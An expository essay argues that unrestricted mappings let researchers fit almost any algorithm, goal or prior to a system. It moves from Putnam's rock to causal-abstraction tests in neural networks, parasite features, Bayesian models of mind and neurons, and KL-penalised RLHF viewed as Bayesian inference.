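Newman showed that it would barely help Russell to say that an arbitrary list isn't a real relation. If we name four events a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" counts as real, and it links a to each of the others but doesn't link the others to one another. We can produce any other structure in a similar way. Newman concluded that Russell had to accept that we know at least one relation directly, such as which events are next to each other in space and time.

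### Does a rock run every program?

In 1988 Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. Putnam matched one that alternates between states A and B to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's physical state is always changing, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings disturb it. So we can call all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and those in the other minutes "B". The rock then goes through ABABABA, the same sequence as the automaton. The same method works for any finite automaton without inputs.

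Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a real implementation has to support counterfactuals. The rock would still have to go from state A to state B if it had been in A for some other reason, or if the weather had been different. It would also have to behave correctly in any states in the automaton's table that never came up in those seven minutes. Putnam's labels guarantee none of this, because they match only a "trace", the sequence of states in a single run. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of a given automaton over a finite time.

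Chalmers then found that his own requirement was too weak. Suppose a device always outputs zero, records every input it receives, and has a dial that stays where it is set. Each history of inputs leaves the device in a different state, so we can label that state with whatever state another automaton would have reached after the same inputs. These labels remain correct under every counterfactual. The device therefore implements every automaton that always outputs zero, including one that tests whether each input is prime before outputting zero.

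To exclude such cases, Chalmers required the states to have several parts, each in its own region of the physical system and able to vary independently. False implementations are still logically possible, but they require every part to record the previous state of every other part. A system with three parts would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger.

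### Swapping states between inputs

Researchers trying to work out what algorithm a trained network uses can apply a test with similar requirements, called causal abstraction. They translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, replace one variable's value with its value from a different input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden units:

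h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm copies p into a variable V₁ and q into V₂, and outputs "true" if both are true.

Suppose we match V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. We run the network on p = 0, q = 1, but replace h₁ with its value from a run on p = 1, q = 1. In the algorithm, this makes V₁ true and leaves V₂ true, so the answer should change to "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The total is only 1.54, and the network answers "false". This is the only one of the 16 possible swaps of h₁ that fails, so the share of successful swaps, called interchange intervention accuracy, is 94%.

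The problem here is the translation. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back recovers p and q. If we swap the first rotated number instead of h₁, all 16 swaps succeed. This rotation is an alignment map, a function that translates a network's internal states into the variables of a proposed algorithm. An alignment map has to be reversible so that, after a swap, we can convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its calculation.

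Geiger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the rotation that makes the most swaps succeed, without changing the network. They trained the network to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. For example, the answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but false for (A, B, C, C). One possible algorithm decides whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. With the best rotation, 100% of swaps in the first layer succeeded for this algorithm, compared with at most 73% when they matched variables to groups of individual neurons. For a rival algorithm that stores the first object until the final step, the success rate was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the test can distinguish some algorithms when rotations are allowed.

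A perfect match doesn't always show what the network is representing. In a language model that classified whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But they could split that representation almost perfectly into two parts, each identifying one of the words. The network seemed to be storing the two words at that point rather than whether one entails the other.

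### Why an unrestricted map always fits

What happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it can then match a network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
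- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The small network above is enough to show how the proof works. Consider a roundabout algorithm for "p and q". It uses a variable V to record whether p equals q, then answers "true" if V and p are both true. We can build an alignment map that relabels the network's activations as follows:

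| Input (p, q) | New label | V | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | true | false |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | false | false |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) | false | true |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | true | true |

Either number in a label is enough to identify the input, so we can read V from the first number and p from the second.

Now we run the network on (1, 0) and swap in the first number from (1, 1), which gives the label (4, 3). No input produces this label, so we can choose which activations it stands for. V and p are both true, so the algorithm's answer is "true", and we choose activations that make the network answer "true" as well, such as h₁ = h₂ = 2. We choose different activations for each of the other 11 mixed labels in the same way, so every swap succeeds.

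We worked out whether p equals q ourselves when we decided what each mixed label should stand for, so no part of the network has to compute it. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough activations to choose from, because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many possible activations.

The labels do the same job as Chalmers's record of inputs. They get around his stricter requirement, that states have independent parts, because each new number can depend on every neuron in the layer. Chalmers wanted each part to have its own physical region, and had warned that the requirement would fail without some such condition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) traces the problem back to Putnam and the philosopher John Searle, and examines whether stricter conditions like Chalmers's solve it. It concludes that, under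 minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the mapping is unconstrained.

### Perfect scores from random networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of different complexity. The simplest matched variables to individual neurons, the next allowed rotations and reflections, and the most complex were reversible neural networks.

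On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps found the equality variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third layer. Complex maps scored close to perfect in every layer. A conclusion about where a network stores a variable can therefore depend on the kind of map used. Even in a network with random weights, which can't do the task, the most complex map made more than 80% of swaps succeed.

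They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learn the task, but with complex maps, 100% of swaps succeeded in randomly initialised models of every size.

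The theorem doesn't cover these random models, since they don't give the right answers. They can probably be matched because their activations still contain the whole sentence in scrambled form, which lets the map learn the task by itself. But on the task with two pairs, every kind of map failed to match the algorithm that stores the first object, with scores staying near 50%. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the maps weren't powerful enough.

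Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest Pythia model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

### Which restrictions help?

That result suggests allowing only linear maps, since their scores rose along with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant information linearly. They share the intuition that the linear result is the meaningful one, but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. Some language models also seem to represent the days of the week on a circle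 and numbers on a helix, which is evidence against assuming linear encoding. A strictly linear test could miss an algorithm that uses such shapes.

Researchers could instead accept complex maps but penalise their complexity, which requires deciding how much accuracy an extra layer is worth. People who study "probes", small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations, have debated this trade-off without resolving it. Researchers can avoid the question by keeping the map's complexity fixed and comparing different networks. The change in score during training is therefore more informative than any single score. Even so, it shows only that the order of the names became easier to extract, which would help any algorithm that uses that order.

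Comparisons with random networks assume that the map's score on a random network doesn't depend on anything the network learned. If a random network scores as high as a trained one, the trained network's score is no evidence that it uses the algorithm. A gap between the scores is evidence that training matters, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because training could improve the match with several algorithms.

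Geiger and colleagues had already tried this comparison with rotations. In small random networks, the search couldn't raise the score above chance, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took the experiment as a check that their method can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That is true of their small networks, but the trend with size is a reason to repeat the comparison for each large model, even with rotations.

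Testing on new inputs is a good way to detect a map that has memorised its examples. Sutter and colleagues' maps scored well on new sentences that reused names from training, but poorly on sentences with unfamiliar names. The new inputs therefore need to differ from the training examples in a way that would expose memorisation. The test also can't detect a false match that follows a simple rule, because such a match will carry over to new inputs.

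### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can produce simple false matches of this kind by joining two unrelated directions in a network's activations. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output.

They begin with an absurd rule of grammar, under which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are". Imagine a language model with an extra neuron that is −1 for male subjects and +1 for female ones, and has no connections to later layers. Another direction controls the verb, which is plural when the activation in that direction is above zero. This activation is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", so the model correctly writes "is".

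We can write the two states as (−1, −0.5) for the man and (1, −0.5) for the woman. We then rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and replace the part of the man's state that lies along the diagonal with the same part of the woman's. This raises both of the man's numbers by 1, giving (0, 0.5), and the model now writes "are". The gender neuron has no effect on anything, but the swap makes it look as if gender controls the verb.

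Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever the groups are compact enough and far enough apart, and they prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. They then found a match for the gender rule in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a rotation with an added two-dimensional linear step. This match would not convince anyone that the model follows the rule, because without a swap the model writes "is" for both men and women.

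The arithmetic example is more worrying, because researchers had taken the proposed variable seriously. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does this too, replacing its "carry" variable with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of these sums right. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in it, but the slightly more flexible map found one that did well on the swap test with held-out sums.

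To test the map, they moved activations within its two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. Sums with a carry were separated from those without one along one diagonal, but the model's answer changed along the other. For subject-verb number agreement, which is a real feature, the inputs were already in the regions that produced the corresponding outputs.

Removing the two dimensions altogether lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% ± 0.13 after removing random pairs of dimensions. So the model hardly needs these dimensions for addition, though it may use them slightly, and language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Using the same separation of the inputs to change the answer by amounts other than ten provided further evidence, because a real carry from the units should add exactly ten.

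The weak point in the argument is the word "unrelated". Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define when two directions in a deep network operate independently, and they offer sufficient conditions instead of a definition. Other researchers have argued that swaps that use normally inactive parts of a network aren't necessarily misleading. That may be right in general, but it doesn't justify the claim about the carry variable, because removing that variable made so little difference.

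### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Another approach tests whether two models work in the same way, without proposing an algorithm for either. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each model by changing only parts that don't affect its performance on the task. They then check whether each variant's activations are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other model. They measure closeness by how accurately a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. The score is 1 if the variants are equally likely to be closer to either model, and 0 if they are always closer to their own original.

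They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed four algorithms that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, then built a transformer for each algorithm and generated 100 variants of it. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so differences in performance can't explain these results.

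For indirect object identification, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies of the models' internals, which found different mechanisms in the two families. There were exceptions, such as an unexpectedly high score between the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and GPT-2 medium, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

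This method doesn't involve a proposed algorithm, so nobody can use it to fit a made-up one to a model. But it compares activations by linear transformation, so it still depends on a choice of mapping, and on correctly identifying the parts of a model that don't matter. A high score also doesn't show what the two models are doing. Sun and Toneva suggest studying a small model in detail and applying the results to a larger model that scores high when compared with it, but then the account of the small model has to be right.

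### The same freedom in physics and probability

Researchers have similar freedom when they apply formulas from physics. Any set of positive probabilities is a Gibbs distribution for some energy. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to energies of 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 at temperature 1. If researchers choose the energies after seeing the probabilities, a match is guaranteed, just as softmax guarantees one for attention in a random network. Mehta and Schwab's mapping between deep learning and renormalisation had the same weakness.

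A restricted energy function can fail to fit the data. In the model of real neurons, the energy depends only on single neurons and pairs. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible firing patterns, so 1,023 probabilities can vary freely, but the model has only 55 adjustable numbers, one for each neuron and one for each pair. With so few, the model could have been wrong, so its correct predictions about larger groups are evidence about the neurons.

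The same counting applies to the linear projections that researchers used to find belief states. A linear formula with 64 activations and a constant can generally match any values on 65 inputs. It usually can't on many more inputs, which is why the projections fit shuffled beliefs poorly and why their fit to the correct beliefs was informative.

Researchers could estimate a prior from a language model's forecasts on one task, then use that prior, unchanged, to predict the model's forecasts on a different task that involves the same hypotheses. This would help them avoid choosing a prior that explains away the model's errors.

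## Does behaving as if optimal mean following a norm?

An as-if optimiser is a system whose behaviour matches the best solution to some problem, whether or not anything in the system represents that problem. Without limits on the problem, every system is an as-if optimiser. For example, researchers who choose a prior after seeing a system's forecasts can usually make the system look like an ideal reasoner, and they have even more freedom if they can also choose its goals.

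### Every behaviour is best for some goal

Economists and AI researchers often describe an ideal chooser as maximising expected utility. The chooser gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The usual argument for this standard is that anyone who departs from it follows a "dominated" strategy, meaning another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, suppose someone will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. After three swaps they have an apple again and are three pennies poorer.

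Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that a very capable AI system would not have to be pursuing goals just because it avoids such losses. For any policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every situation, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to every complete history the policy could produce and 0 to every other history. The policy is then certain to get a utility of 1, and no policy can do better. Grace (2021), who disagrees with Shah's conclusion, illustrates the argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 to a life of exactly those twitches.

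The fruit trader's behaviour can be explained in the same way, because they may simply value histories that contain three pointless swaps. They look irrational only if we assume that the fruit and money they end up with are all they care about, and that they prefer more money to less. No utility function that meets those assumptions fits the three swaps, so the claim that the trader maximises one is false. But if utility can depend on the whole history, everybody maximises some utility function.

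### A prior for every admissible rule

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a less trivial result in the 1940s, the complete class theorem. The theorem concerns rules that choose an action from data. A rule's "risk" in a given state of the world is its average loss in that state. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. If there are finitely many states, and rules may also be chosen at random, every admissible rule has the lowest average risk under some prior. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions on the losses and the available rules, and some admissible rules are then only limits of Bayesian ones. For example, the average of several measurements is an admissible estimate of a length under squared error, but Bayesian estimates only approach it as the prior gets wider.

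Consider a doctor with a test that is right 80% of the time, for both ill and healthy patients. If every mistake is equally bad, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Mistakes with ill patients | Mistakes with healthy patients | Best if the prior probability of illness is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0% | 100% | above 80% |
| Treat after a positive test | 20% | 20% | between 20% and 80% |
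| Treat no one | 100% | 0% | below 20% |
| Treat after a negative test | 80% | 80% | never best |

A doctor who treats everyone therefore acts as if more than 80% of patients were ill. But treating everyone is also best for a doctor who thinks half of them are ill and regards a missed illness as more than four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A doctor who earns a fee for each treatment might do the same without thinking about illness. The theorem excludes only the last rule in the table, and only because we fixed the losses, since that rule would be best for a doctor who wanted to make mistakes.

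Behaviour alone thus can't separate beliefs from goals. Active inference theorists merge the two in their "prior preferences". Gershman notes that one can always write utilities as log probabilities, but that it is an empirical question whether the beliefs and preferences revealed by an animal's behaviour coincide.

### Reading beliefs into a neuron

In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) infer from the complete class theorem that any neural network that minimises a cost function can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference under some prior. This claim is looser than Wald's result, which concerns admissible decision rules for a problem with a stated loss. Isomura and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't specify the network's model of the world, so they derive one directly for a particular class of networks.

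The idea is easiest to see in a single neuron with activity x between 0 and 1, inputs o, connection strengths W and a threshold term h. Its activity changes according to

dx/dt ∝ −ln[x/(1 − x)] + W·o + h

Isomura and colleagues then work backwards to a cost function that this motion descends. For one neuron and one set of inputs, it is

L = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − x(W·o + h)

The first two terms of L sum to the negative entropy of a choice between two options, and the last term is an average energy. L is therefore a free energy at temperature 1, and a softmax over the two options minimizes it.

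To read the neuron as Bayesian, let x be the probability that some hidden source is on. Suppose the neuron has one input, which is on 75% of the time when the source is on and 25% of the time when it is off. If the source is on half the time, the posterior when the input is on is 0.75, and a neuron with W = 2.20 and h = −1.10 settles at that value. If the source is on 80% of the time, the posterior is 0.92, which the neuron reaches if we add 1.39 to h, so the threshold acts as the prior. But any W and h correspond to some prior and some input reliability, so the Bayesian reading fits a neuron with random connections equally well.

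Only the assumption that connections change to lower the same cost could be false. It implies a learning rule that combines Hebb's rule with a term that keeps each connection within bounds. For networks that also act, Isomura and colleagues assume that a signal such as dopamine arrives after a decision and reverses the Hebbian part of the learning if the outcome was bad. They interpret this signal as the network's estimate of risk. They say the network's inferences and decisions are optimal for a task only if the priors implied by its thresholds match the true ones.

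### What the cultured neurons did

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested the learning rule on living cells. They grew neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and used 32 to stimulate the culture once a second. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half of the stimulating electrodes followed the first source 75% of the time and the second 25%, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembles picking out one voice at a party. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and some mainly to the second.

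The researchers estimated the thresholds and initial connection strengths from the first ten sessions, then let the model run without further data. They report that it predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in session 100, and that its error in predicting connection strengths stayed below 4%. They acknowledge that the free energy principle can arguably describe any data, which is why they wanted this kind of prediction. The prediction could have failed, and it is far more specific than predicting that neurons would learn to play *Pong*.

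The details of the method weaken the result somewhat. Most of the recordings from untreated cultures came from an earlier study, so the predictions were about existing data that the model hadn't used. The researchers classified electrodes by their average preference over all 100 sessions, so the later responses helped decide which electrodes went into the averages used to test the predictions. Each session also repeated the same 256 stimuli. The researchers didn't measure the connection strengths directly but calculated them from the responses using the model's own formula, so the 4% figure isn't a separate success. It would help to compare the model's predictions with a simpler forecast, such as one in which the responses stay as they were in session 10.

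Even a perfect prediction would support the model of the neurons more than the Bayesian interpretation of it. The cost function L and the variational free energy are the same function, so one could derive all of these predictions from the equations for activity and learning without using Bayes' rule.

### Priors fitted after the fact

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for years. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that Bayesian models of the mind are "significantly unconstrained", partly because their assumptions about the environment generally aren't based on measurements. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that researchers already consider the structure of the environment and compare models rigorously.

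Bowers and Davis give detailed cases in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), including the illusion that things move more slowly when contrast is low. Yair Weiss and colleagues explained it with a prior that favours slow speeds, which has more influence when low contrast makes measurements noisier. If the measured speed is 10 and the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 4, the best estimate is 8 when the measurement noise has a variance of 1, but only 5 when it has a variance of 4. Weiss and colleagues admitted that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast. Two defenders of the model replied that a prior that rises at high speeds would fit that too.

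The goal that researchers assume can be just as flexible. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump early. One team of researchers argued that jumping early is optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal without having jumped. Bowers and Davis find the explanation reasonable, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that goalkeepers only aim to prevent goals.

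Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bayesian modellers rarely aim to show that people are optimal. They describe a Bayesian model as a hypothesis about which problem people are solving. It doesn't specify a mechanism, just as a theory of aerodynamics explains a wing's shape without describing muscle or bone. They argue that particular models can be false, but that the Bayesian framework, like the germ theory of disease, should be judged by whether it produces useful models. They also deny that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than other models.

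Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, replied that they had never said they did. They accept that the test of the framework is whether it is productive, but add that when a model fits, a different prior and likelihood would quite likely fit too, so the fit is weak evidence about the problem people are solving. They also argue that any reasonably good method of solving a problem will give answers close to the Bayesian ones, so researchers need to compare the two in cases where their answers differ.

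Griffiths and colleagues are right that a framework doesn't have to be falsifiable, but this limits what a successful model can show. The model's success supports its particular prior and goal, provided that the researchers didn't adjust them to fit the data. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum met this condition when they studied how people predict everyday quantities such as life spans. They measured the real distributions first and derived the model's predictions from those, so people's predictions could have turned out to be badly wrong.

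### A standard has to allow mistakes

In the experiment on cultured neurons, some dishes contained bicuculline, which made the neurons more excitable, and others contained diazepam, which made them less so. In both cases the neurons developed far less selectivity. The researchers had simulated this by giving an ideal observer a prior of 0.8 or 0.2 that each source was on, instead of the correct 0.5. The match is some evidence that excitability acts like a prior, though many other models would also predict that neurons learn badly when they are too active or too quiet.

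But on this reading, the cultures that separated the sources and the cultures that failed were all Bayesian, and they differed in how good their priors were. Being Bayesian therefore can't be the standard by which one culture did better than another. The standard is the experimenters' task of separating the sources, which a culture can fail.

The general argument is that a standard that nothing could violate can't distinguish working correctly from working incorrectly. A calculator that displays 5 for 2 + 2 has made a mistake in arithmetic. If the standard were instead that it should display whatever its circuits produce, no answer could count as either mistaken or correct. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) about a person who keeps a private diary of a sensation. He argued that if whatever seems right to the diarist is right, it makes no sense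 to speak of being right.

A system can follow a norm without ever making a mistake. A perfect calculator does arithmetic although it never gets a sum wrong, because we can say what a wrong answer would be. But a normative claim needs some reason why the standard applies to the system, not just a standard that could be violated. Most rocks fail to be cubes, but they aren't doing anything badly, because that standard doesn't apply to them.

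### What could earn a normative claim?

Researchers need at least to fix the prior and the goal independently, because otherwise there is no definite standard for the behavior to meet. For the goalkeepers, this could mean filming penalties in private training. If they jump early to avoid looking idle, they should wait more often when nobody is watching. If they jump just as early in private, that counts against the social explanation, and researchers should avoid adding a new goal to save it.

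A system could meet an independent standard by accident, but if it was selected or trained for the task, there is a reason to expect the match. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but natural selection favoured them for pumping, so a heart fails if it stops pumping but not if it pumps well in silence. Griffiths and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they say that a teleological explanation, one that refers to what something is for, accounts for why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another.

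An artificial network's history is much easier to establish than a brain's, because its designers chose the loss. A language model trained on log loss can therefore fail as a forecaster of text by a standard that isn't arbitrary. Likewise, when the simulated mouse had learned to visit a corner but not yet to find the cheese, its behaviour maximised the trivial utility function perfectly but failed by the reward it was trained on. Training makes a standard relevant but doesn't guarantee that the network meets it. Bowers and Davis note that biologists and psychologists often expect evolution to produce solutions that are good enough, or better than the alternatives, but not optimal.

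If a system detected and corrected its own deviations, that would be stronger evidence that it follows a norm. A thermostat turns on the heating when an open window cools the room. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, so returning isn't sufficient. Unlike the marble, the thermostat compares the temperature with a setting, and if someone turns the dial, it corrects towards the new value.

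Researchers could look for something similar in a language model that has failed the martingale test, which requires that forecasts not drift without new evidence. They could insert a badly drifted forecast into the text and see whether later forecasts return to the Bayesian value. They would then have to find a part of the model that registers the discrepancy and check whether changing that part changes the correction. A program that computes Bayes' rule without monitoring whether its forecasts meet the standard would fail this demanding test of self-correction, even though its forecasts would be perfect.

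### Is "as if" good enough?

An instrumentalist, who judges theories by how well they predict, may see no need for any of this. If people behave as if they were Bayesian, a Bayesian model predicts what they will do, whatever is going on in their heads. Many psychologists use Bayesian models this way. Bowers and Davis quote two vision researchers who say that people match ideal performance in a number of tasks, but that no one knows whether people do this with Bayesian machinery or simple rules of thumb.

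For prediction under familiar conditions this is a good answer, provided that someone has specified the model, as Gershman also requires.

As-if descriptions are harder to use for prediction when conditions change. Suppose the doctors who treat everyone learn that the disease has been eradicated. A doctor who believed that most patients were ill will stop, while one who wanted the fees may carry on. The same as-if description fit both doctors until then, so it can't predict which will stop. Predicting that requires knowing something about what produces the behaviour, such as whether the doctor responds to evidence about illness.

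In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston argues that the mathematical equivalence between neural activity and inference justifies interpreting any brain, at a suitable scale, in terms of purpose. But an equivalence that holds for any brain also holds for a damaged one. It therefore can't establish what the brain is for, since that would have to include what the damaged brain fails to do. An instrumentalist can accept "as if" as a useful description and still look elsewhere for a purpose.

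### Is training with a KL penalty Bayesian inference?

The training of chatbots provides a case where the standard is unusually clear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust a language model to produce texts with a high predicted reward, r(x). If they did only this, the best policy would be to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀, and maximise

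J(π) = average reward − β KL(π || π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The proof is the one used for softmax. Substituting π\* into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π || π\*)

and since the first term doesn't depend on π, J is highest when π equals π\*. Suppose the original model gives three replies with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With β = 0.25, the third reply gets about 95%. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for the whole sequence of states an AI agent passes through, and describes the proof as mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference.

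π\* has the form of a posterior, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. To make this concrete, imagine an editor who reads replies from the original model and accepts each with a probability of exp((r − 2)/β), which for β = 1 is 14%, 37% or 100%. Given that the editor accepted a reply, the probabilities of the three are exactly those above. No such editor exists, though. The reward becomes evidence only because someone decided to treat it that way, and the strength of the evidence depends on β, which the engineers choose.

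Korbak and colleagues think the Bayesian description explains more than the usual reinforcement learning one. They point out that reinforcement learning without the penalty makes models repetitive, while a related method that brings a model close to a target distribution, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that closeness to a target accounts for the success, and that "reinforcement learning" is just a redescription. Comparing what happens when each ingredient is missing is a good way to argue for this. But the comparison supports the claim that a spread-out target matters, and one can choose such a target without thinking of it as a posterior.

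The theorem also describes only the optimum, which a trained model may not reach. Korbak and colleagues note that a given network may be unable to represent π\*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that training approaches the Bayesian form as it converges, but that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. There is no particular reason to expect a model stopped early to be at π\*.

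Korbak and colleagues cite a finding that, during training, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. They say that the Bayesian account can't yet explain this. Early in training, almost any smooth change would produce this pattern, because a small change of size ε alters the average reward in proportion to ε and the divergence in proportion to ε². Deriving the early pattern from Bayes' rule would therefore be little evidence that training is Bayesian.

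A model that did reach π\* would be right by the standard of the reward model, which may differ from what people want. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one, and regard this distinction as a main advantage of their view. The target is hard to get right because people disagree. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, the people who compared texts agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

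The trained model also would not have to perform Bayesian inference when it answers a question, because training would already have combined the prior with the reward and stored the result in the weights. The model could therefore approximate a Bayesian posterior without weighing evidence by Bayes' rule.

One could test the first of those claims on a task with few possible answers by recording each answer's probability before and after training and plotting ln(π/π₀) against the reward. If the model has reached the optimum, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1/β. The rewards have to be the ones used in training, because rewards calculated from the finished model as β ln(π/π₀) would put any model's points exactly on the line.
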